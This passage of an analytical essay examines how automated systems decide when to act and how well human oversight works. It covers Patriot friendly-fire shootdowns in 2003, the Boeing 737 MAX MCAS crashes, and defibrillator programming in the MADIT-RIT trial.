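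Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the crew's role depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode an operator authorises each launch (in the loop), while in automatic mode the operator only supervises (on the loop). An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a track is easier to misread. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the apparent success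 made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on the automatic mode, but it had no effect.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no answer and fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

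The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

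The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for an aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew couldn't follow them without knowing that theirs was broken.

The battery could send the encrypted IFF query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Loading them might not have helped, since a power failure could have stopped the Tornado from answering either query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not considered the Patriot positions.

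CENTCOM's investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes because they did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

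The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. They may be timing different things, such as the whole approach and the final decision, but neither says so. The crew could have tried to radio its neighbour if it had a minute, but in ten seconds it could have done little more than read the screen.

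### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second check of each target before any missile was fired.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala in central Iraq. According to CENTCOM's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and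 the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

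Unlike CENTCOM's summary, his account explains how a weapon aimed at a ballistic missile could hit a much slower jet. Hawley's team had also read documents from the official inquiries. In a press account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a reporter travelling with a Patriot unit described crews sometimes seeing incoming missiles that didn't exist. But Hawley's own 2007 report says that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to CENTCOM's version. The public record doesn't settle whether the radars misread a real aircraft or tracked something that wasn't there.

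Either way, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the same fault could have caused errors in both.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM decided against disciplinary action.

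### Nine missiles and two aircraft

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory's 2007 report gives the fratricide rate as 18%, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also combines two kinds of detection. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were identified correctly, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado.

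The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriot engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area it had to defend. Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the board considered the ninth probable. The attacking missiles caused no damage or casualties among coalition forces. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets.

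The same report explains how Patriot could do so well against missiles and still endanger its own side. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, two mistaken engagements would be an error rate of one in a million. Because real missiles were so rare by comparison, even that rate would be enough to make two of the 11 engagements wrong.

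The board found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had won the support to fix it. It also found that the different services' radars and command posts shared far less information than commanders tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

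Hawley's team put more weight on how the Army had prepared its crews. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and the Army didn't cover it in training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews practised set routines and learned to trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

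Hawley had been making this argument since 1992, so he had a stake in the explanation. But the RAF inquiry independently criticised the same habits of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. It also said the crew's training had focused on general threats, with too little attention to Iraqi weapons or spotting false alarms.

### Could the crews really say no?

In both cases, a person could have prevented the launch. The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew itself fired at the Tornado, though it doesn't name the operating mode. So there was at least a formal human veto, but its usefulness depended on what information the crew had that the computer lacked, and on the risks of not firing.

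The crew had little independent information. The lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm that the track was a missile, but a missing reply was already one of Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, so the crew was counting the same evidence twice. The RAF inquiry thought that with a better picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. Better training alone could not have given the crew that picture, but it might have taught them how often friendly aircraft fail to reply.

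If the missile had been real and the crew had held fire, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives, and left the troops they were protecting exposed to ballistic missiles. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose this would be three times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, so the action threshold is a 25% probability that the track is a missile. Suppose also that one in ten friendly aircraft fails to answer an IFF query, while a missile never answers. If 1 in 1,000 tracks that look like an anti-radiation missile really is one, a missing reply raises the probability to only about 1%, and the crew should hold fire. If 1 in 20 is real, the probability rises to about 34%, and the crew should fire. Patriot's broad criteria made more sense for the second situation, but Iraq in 2003 was probably closer to the first.

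The crew could also have waited. The RAF inquiry concluded that if they had, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. If they really had a minute, they could have waited for part of it and still had time to fire. If they had less than ten seconds, waiting would have carried most of the risk of refusing to fire.

The standby order before the F/A-18 was shot down should have given people a stronger veto, because the missiles would stay on the ground unless someone acted. By Hawley's account, the tactical director gave up that veto without realising it, because he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The remaining safeguard was to abort the interceptor in flight, but by then the crews of two batteries and the command centre staff all believed the missile they had detected was real.

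Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This description fits both cases, though the Tornado's loss suggests that even a well-trained crew needs a source of information besides the computer. Hawley partly blames automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments.

The fear of missing a real attack can also be well founded. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that on 1 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, a drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait after radar failed to detect it and no alarm sounded. The next morning, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all survived. Press reports, including Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*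 and NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, attribute this to a human fighter pilot. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced an investigation, but no official finding on the cause seems to have appeared. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in late September that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification.

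### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

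In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to show a cockpit warning if its IFF failed. The ministry was carrying out these recommendations in 2004. They address a weakness that no Patriot crew could have fixed, which was that the Tornado's crew had no way of knowing their IFF was not responding.

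The Defense Science Board called for better identification friend or foe (IFF), protected corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. The Army rewrote some of the software and tried out a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which could take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in the van. But Hawley reported in 2007 that mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of the new software. In its request to release the software, the Army mostly ignored the problems with crew performance and training.

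By 2017, the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Instructors used incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews how to question a classification. But Hawley found that unit training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Poor preparation has also been a problem in the Navy. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and that a Navy investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

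Hawley would keep the automatic mode. He argues that operators who insist on controlling every step could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles and let some through. The Defense Science Board expected the task to become harder in future wars, when Patriot would have to defend against missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew would then need to let the computer act quickly against the missiles while checking how it had classified the aircraft. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it gives operators few ways to do that.

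## Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor and a repeated automatic command

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down, acted on the reading of a single sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots about MCAS, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 knew that their system could act by itself. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to counter a mistaken command, but Boeing had never tested whether they could do so amid the other alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off.

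### From a sensor reading to a nose-down command

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* says Boeing found during early design that these engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low ones.

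KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's account of the Lion Air crash, describes how a single sensor could trigger MCAS. A vane on each side of the forward fuselage turns with the airflow and sends its angle to the flight control computer on that side. Only one of the two computers ran MCAS on a given flight, and the two alternated between flights. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and that computer's vane showed an angle above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser regardless of the other vane's reading.

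The stabiliser's position runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to about 17, with each unit equal to one degree. The first command on the Lion Air flight lasted 10 seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8. On the Ethiopian flight, the first command lasted 9 seconds and moved it from 4.6 to 2.1.

Pilots could stop or reverse a command with the trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command. KNKT explains that the design assumed pilots would trim the aircraft back to neutral each time. If they corrected only part of the movement, the next command started from a position further nose-down. MCAS limited the size of each command but not the total movement. With the stabilizer starting at 4.6 units, two uncorrected commands of 2.5 units would use up all the nose-down travel.

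On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the electric motor from trimming the nose down by pulling back on the control column, which they would do instinctively. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still shut off the motor with two switches beside the throttles, but then they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

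### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The installation test didn't reveal that the replacement read 21° too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the controls were too heavy to hold back. The captain shut off the stabiliser motor, switched it on again, felt the nose drop, and shut it off for the rest of the flight.

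In Jakarta, he logged a warning light and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutoff switches. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft.

The 737 was supposed to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the readings from its two vanes differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. A software mistake had tied this message to an optional gauge that only about 20% of airlines had chosen, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. KNKT thinks the message would have led the crew to report the fault and the engineer to check the sensor. The aircraft had readings from both vanes, which could have exposed the false one, but neither MCAS nor the crew received a comparison of them.

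The next morning, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Within 40 seconds the pilots also had a take-off configuration warning and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. When the flaps came up, MCAS gave its first command. The captain had the flaps extended again, with no way of knowing that this disabled MCAS.

The flaps were later retracted again, and KNKT's timeline shows 26 more automatic commands in the last six and a half minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up after each of the first 21 and kept the aircraft under control. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist and reading it aloud. Air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem.

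Then the captain handed over control. The first officer trimmed back only briefly between the automatic commands, and in less than a minute the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The previous crew's recovery shows that pilots could survive the fault, but that crew had a third person watching the flight path and had discussed the aircraft's earlier problems with an engineer before take-off. KNKT also found weaknesses in the accident crew. The first officer's training record, for example, showed trouble handling aircraft. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in all (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

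### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive about false angle-of-attack readings on the 737 MAX. Pilots were to shut off the stabiliser motor if it kept trimming the nose down, and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators, covers the accident four months later, on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5° in three quarters of a second, while the right vane showed about 15°. No airliner climbs at 74.5°, so a simple plausibility check would have rejected the reading. Such a check might have missed the Lion Air fault, because a normal angle plus 21° can still be plausible.

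The captain's stick shaker started, his airspeed and altitude displays read low, and an anti-ice warning came on. The autopilot engaged on the third attempt but disconnected after 32 seconds. The false reading also cut off valid commands to the automatic throttle without an explicit alert, and the engines stayed near take-off power. After the flaps came up, the flight recorder captured four MCAS commands:

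| Command began (local time) | Duration | Stabiliser afterwards, from 4.6 units |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | 9 seconds | 2.1, trimmed back to 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | about 7 seconds | trimmed back to 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | no movement, motor shut off | 2.3 |
| 8:43:21 | about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

After the second command, the first officer suggested shutting off the motor, and the captain agreed. The FAA had prescribed this step, and it stopped MCAS. But it left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. According to the Ethiopian preliminary report of April 2019, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working. The aircraft was also flying above its maximum operating speed, and high speed makes the manual trim wheel harder to turn.

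About two and a half minutes later, the flight recorder recorded two short electric trim inputs, which means the motor was back on. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS gave its last command. The aircraft crashed less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people on board.

EAIB named MCAS and the false reading as the probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes objections from the NTSB and the French investigators that EAIB's report neglected the crew's performance. NTSB (2023) also disputed other findings. The objection about the crew has some merit, because the pilots left the power high and turned the trim motor back on. But the safety analysis was still flawed, because it relied on the assumption that crews would respond better than this.

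### The pilots as an untested safeguard

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer rates the severity of each possible failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The FAA's guidance allows major failures to be more frequent than catastrophic ones, whose limit KNKT gives as one in a billion. US rules also bar any single fault from causing a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that one broken vane could trigger.

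The lower rating depended on how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, use the normal controls to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and promptly trim away the remaining force. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which referred to "immediate action". Published accounts say Boeing allowed pilots three or four seconds to respond. In the accidents, the Lion Air captain first trimmed back about 11 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser, and the Ethiopian captain after about 14.

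Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate a broken angle-of-attack sensor, so the stick shaker didn't activate and the instruments didn't disagree. The pilots had only one problem to identify, and everything they saw and felt was a sign of it.

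The accident crews had several alarms that called for different responses. A stick shaker warns that the nose may be too high, but the danger was that MCAS was pushing it too low. An airspeed disagreement leads pilots to the checklist that the Lion Air first officer was reading. A turning trim wheel is also ambiguous, because another automatic function often moves the stabiliser during a normal climb.

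In its September 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. The weakness resembles a common-cause failure. The pilots were supposed to be a safeguard independent of the sensor, but the fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for them to recognise what MCAS was doing. Investigators compared three flights with this fault, and two crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the two crashes suggest that the pilots were not a dependable safeguard against this fault.

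Pilots also had less time to respond than Boeing had assumed. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which relays reporting by The Seattle Times, Boeing had reasoned that pulling back on the column would be enough. But in a simulator test after the Lion Air crash, investigators and Boeing found the column "too heavy" to move after two commands that the pilot hadn't countered.

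The NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a real failure would produce. It wanted the same requirement for manufacturers of other airliners wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already described the methods for assessing human error as not "very satisfactory".

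### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In November 2020, the FAA issued a directive allowing it to fly again with new software.

To guard against a single faulty sensor, MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. The readings differed by about 21° on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59° on the Ethiopian one, so this check would have kept MCAS off on both flights.

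The other changes limit the damage if MCAS still acts on a false reading, for example because both vanes are wrong by a similar amount. MCAS can give only one command for each episode of high angle of attack and resets only after the angle has fallen, so pilots who trim back no longer set off another command five seconds later. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that even a crew that is slow to trim or doesn't recognise the problem can still control the nose with the column alone.

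If MCAS is shut down, it can't help when the angle of attack really is too high, but this loss appears to be small. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said its flight tests showed that the MAX was stable without MCAS. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing that help, MCAS should act only when the probability that the angle is too high is above about 99.9%, which is far more confidence than one vane can justify. False stall warnings were a familiar fault. Boeing's records contained 27 reports of stick shakers activating during or soon after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018.

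Some critics asked why the aircraft should have MCAS at all. The FAA replied that the MAX needed MCAS to meet the handling standards but could continue to fly and land safely if the system failed. Others wanted a third sensor because, with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The FAA considered two sufficient because MCAS shuts down when they disagree. EASA also approved the aircraft's return to service, but got Boeing to commit to making the angle-of-attack system more resilient.

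A broken angle-of-attack vane still sets off the stick shaker and the other alarms, which is the objection closest to the NTSB's. The FAA relied on revised checklists, a working alert for disagreement between the sensors, and compulsory simulator training. EASA and Canada's regulator also let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, but the FAA did not. In December 2022, the US Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX with another safeguard against false angle-of-attack readings and a way to turn off false stall warnings.

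## Implanted defibrillators: a trial of waiting before acting

Boeing expected pilots to correct a mistaken MCAS command. An implanted defibrillator has to work without that backup, because the patient may be unconscious within seconds and no clinician is there to approve the treatment. A doctor decides in advance when the device should act, by programming it to treat heart rhythms that stay above a set rate for a set time. In 2012 a randomised trial called MADIT-RIT tested the effects of setting a higher rate or a longer time.

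### How the device recognises a dangerous rhythm

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart, usually through a wire threaded into it. It is meant to treat two rhythms that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In *ventricular fibrillation*, the muscle quivers, blood stops circulating, and the patient soon dies without a shock. *Ventricular tachycardia* is fast but organised. Some episodes cause fainting or turn into fibrillation, but others stop by themselves.

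The device measures the time between beats. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the heart rate must first stay above a programmed limit for a programmed time before the device treats it. The device can then try *antitachycardia pacing*, a burst of small pulses slightly faster than the rhythm. Pacing is painless and may interrupt the rhythm, but occasionally speeds it up. If pacing fails, or the doctor has not programmed it, the device delivers a shock.

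A fast heart rate doesn't show where the rhythm started. Atrial fibrillation and other *supraventricular* rhythms, which begin above the ventricles, can push the rate past the limit without threatening the patient's life. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* lists exercise among the causes of needless shocks in children. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) describes how modern devices also check the shape and regularity of the beats, how suddenly the fast rhythm began, and whether the upper and lower chambers are beating in step. These checks sometimes fail, and a device may also count one beat twice or mistake electrical noise from a failing wire for heartbeats.

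Cardiologists call a treatment *appropriate* if the rhythm was ventricular and *inappropriate* if it was not, so an inappropriate treatment is a response to a false positive. The American College of Cardiology's *How Many ICD Patients Receive Appropriate Shock Therapy By 10 Years?* (2025) describes a study by Curtis and colleagues of 237,627 people with ICDs from one manufacturer. Within ten years, an estimated 33% had received an appropriate shock and 19% an inappropriate one. Experts checked only a sample of 595 episodes, so these figures depend on how well that sample represents the rest.

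### The harm on each side

An inappropriate shock hurts, and the patient is usually awake when it happens. It can leave the patient anxious about the next one, and *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* warns that it can provoke an abnormal rhythm. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* cites evidence that shocks can weaken the heart muscle. Leong and colleagues note that the risk of needless treatment leads some patients to refuse an ICD or have its treatments switched off, which leaves them unprotected if a dangerous rhythm occurs.

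In SCD-HeFT, a trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, deaths over five years were 23% lower with an implanted defibrillator (ICD) than with a placebo. But ICDs miss some of the rhythms they are meant to treat. The electrical signal in ventricular fibrillation can be so weak and erratic that the device doesn't count enough fast beats. Leong and colleagues cite an autopsy study that attributed 6.4% of sudden deaths among people with ICDs to a failure to treat fibrillation.

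The action threshold for fibrillation should be very low, since missing it is usually fatal. The right setting for a rhythm of 180 beats a minute was much less obvious. Doctors had usually programmed devices to treat it within seconds, in case it got worse.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT enrolled 1,500 people with weak hearts who had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm and were getting an ICD as a precaution, which doctors call *primary prevention*. It assigned them at random to three groups with different settings, and an independent panel judged whether each treatment was appropriate. The settings and results below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial*:

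| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | no treatment, monitoring only | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients per 100 with inappropriate treatment | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Patients per 100 with appropriate treatment | 22 | 9 | 6 |
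| Patients per 100 who fainted | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Deaths per 100 patients | 6.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The trial's main measure was the first inappropriate treatment. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.21 for the high-rate group and 0.24 for the delayed group, each compared with conventional settings. For every hundred patients, about 16 fewer had an inappropriate treatment with the higher rate limit and 15 fewer with the longer delay.

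Over an average follow-up of 1.4 years, the high-rate group also had 3.4 fewer deaths per hundred patients, and the delayed group had 2.3 fewer. The hazard ratios for death were 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02), so only the high-rate result was statistically significant.

The trial used fainting to measure harm from waiting, because a patient faints when a fast rhythm stops the heart from pumping enough blood to the brain. Similar percentages of patients fainted in each group, but the hazard ratios were 1.32 (0.71 to 2.47) for the high-rate group and 1.09 (0.58 to 2.05) for the delayed group. The trial found no clear increase in fainting, but too few patients fainted to rule out a doubling of the risk with either setting.

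### Real detections that needed no treatment

The share of patients who received appropriate treatment fell from 22% to 9% in the high-rate group and 6% in the delayed group, so the settings did more than filter out false positives. Nearly all of the fall was in pacing, and the number of patients who received an appropriate shock hardly changed.

The other two groups did not have more shocks, fainting or deaths than the conventional group, so many of the ventricular rhythms that the conventional devices paced must have been able to stop by themselves or do no serious harm. Schuger, Daubert and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the MADIT-RIT data to study these episodes in *Reassessing the role of antitachycardia pacing in fast ventricular arrhythmias*. In *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) describe their findings as evidence that ventricular rhythms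 often end by themselves, even at 200 beats a minute or more.

So a true detection does not prove that action is needed. In the action threshold, *p* should be the probability that holding back would do harm, which can be much lower than the probability that the rhythm is ventricular. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 detections at 180 beats a minute are real ventricular tachycardias, but 72 of those would stop on their own within a minute. If a device acts at once on every detection, 80% of its treatments are for real ventricular tachycardias, but only 8% are needed.

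If the device waits a minute, only 8 of the real tachycardias are left. If half of the 20 harmless rhythms have also stopped, 8 of the remaining 18 episodes need treatment, so the share of treatments that are needed rises from 8% to 44%. The delay improves the decision without a better sensor or algorithm, because the device can detect whether the episode ends on its own. But 8 patients wait a minute for treatment they need. At 250 beats a minute or more, that would be too dangerous, so even the delayed group's devices waited only 2.5 seconds at those rates.

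More direct evidence comes from wearable defibrillators, which some patients use while doctors decide whether they need an implant. A conscious wearer can press a button to stop an impending shock, so these devices have a human on the loop. De Sensi and colleagues report that 22 of the 781 wearers in a European registry cancelled a total of 47 shocks. In 24 of those episodes, the device had correctly detected a sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the wearer was well enough to press the button. The registry shows that these wearers didn't need a shock at that moment, but not what would have happened to them without any treatment.

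*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a similar arrangement for implants, in which patients confirm treatment through a phone app. A patient who has passed out can't confirm anything, so the device would have to go ahead with treatment if it got no response.

Success rates can hide unnecessary treatment, because a treatment appears to work whenever the rhythm stops, even if it was about to stop anyway. In PainFREE Rx II, a trial from 2004, pacing ended 81% of fast ventricular tachycardias, or 72% after statistical adjustment. In APPRAISE ATP, published twenty years later, it ended 54%. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) explains that devices in the earlier trial waited less time before pacing, so they treated episodes that would have ended on their own.

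### Did fewer treatments save lives?

Needless treatment may damage weak hearts, which would explain the fall in deaths. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, analysed the 71 deaths in MADIT-RIT. Inappropriate treatment was associated with 2.6 times the risk of death, and an appropriate shock with 6.3 times the risk. But a failing heart is more likely to produce fast rhythms, so these patients may already have been closer to death.

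Later evidence mostly suggests that the underlying illness, rather than the shocks, explains the higher risk of death. *Survival After Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (Aktaş, Younis and colleagues, 2021) combined five trials, including MADIT-RIT. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Survival After ICD Shocks* (2021), appropriate shocks were associated with a higher risk of death among the 5,516 patients, but inappropriate shocks alone were not. Shocks set off by electrical noise are a particularly good test because they have little to do with how sick the heart is. In a study whose abstract Stanford Health Care reproduces, patients whose first shock came from noise or a misread signal died at about the same rate as patients who had no shock.

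In MADIT-RIT, inappropriate pacing fell more than inappropriate shocks did. Inappropriate shocks affected 31 patients with conventional settings, 14 in the high-rate group and 15 in the delayed group. Inappropriate pacing affected 104, 20 and 25 respectively. If fewer treatments did save lives, the drop in pacing was probably a large part of the reason. The American College of Cardiology's review suggests that needless pacing may do more harm than doctors had thought. Ruwald and colleagues found no extra risk in patients whose only appropriate treatment was pacing (hazard ratio 1.02), but there were so few deaths that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.36 to 2.88.

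APPRAISE ATP tested pacing more directly by randomly assigning 2,595 primary-prevention patients to devices that tried pacing before a shock or to devices that only gave shocks. Over five years, 15.1% of patients died with pacing and 13.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pacing delayed the first shock but did not significantly reduce the total number of shocks. It also sped up 3.7% of the tachycardias, so even this partial action can do harm.

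Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit in MADIT-RIT. The percentages correspond to 34 deaths with conventional settings, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. At least 23 of the 71 deaths were unrelated to the heart, and the trial's main purpose was to count inappropriate treatments. The confidence interval for the high-rate group runs from a 15% to a 76% reduction in deaths. The trial also doesn't show that a higher rate limit works better than a longer delay, since the difference of five deaths between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

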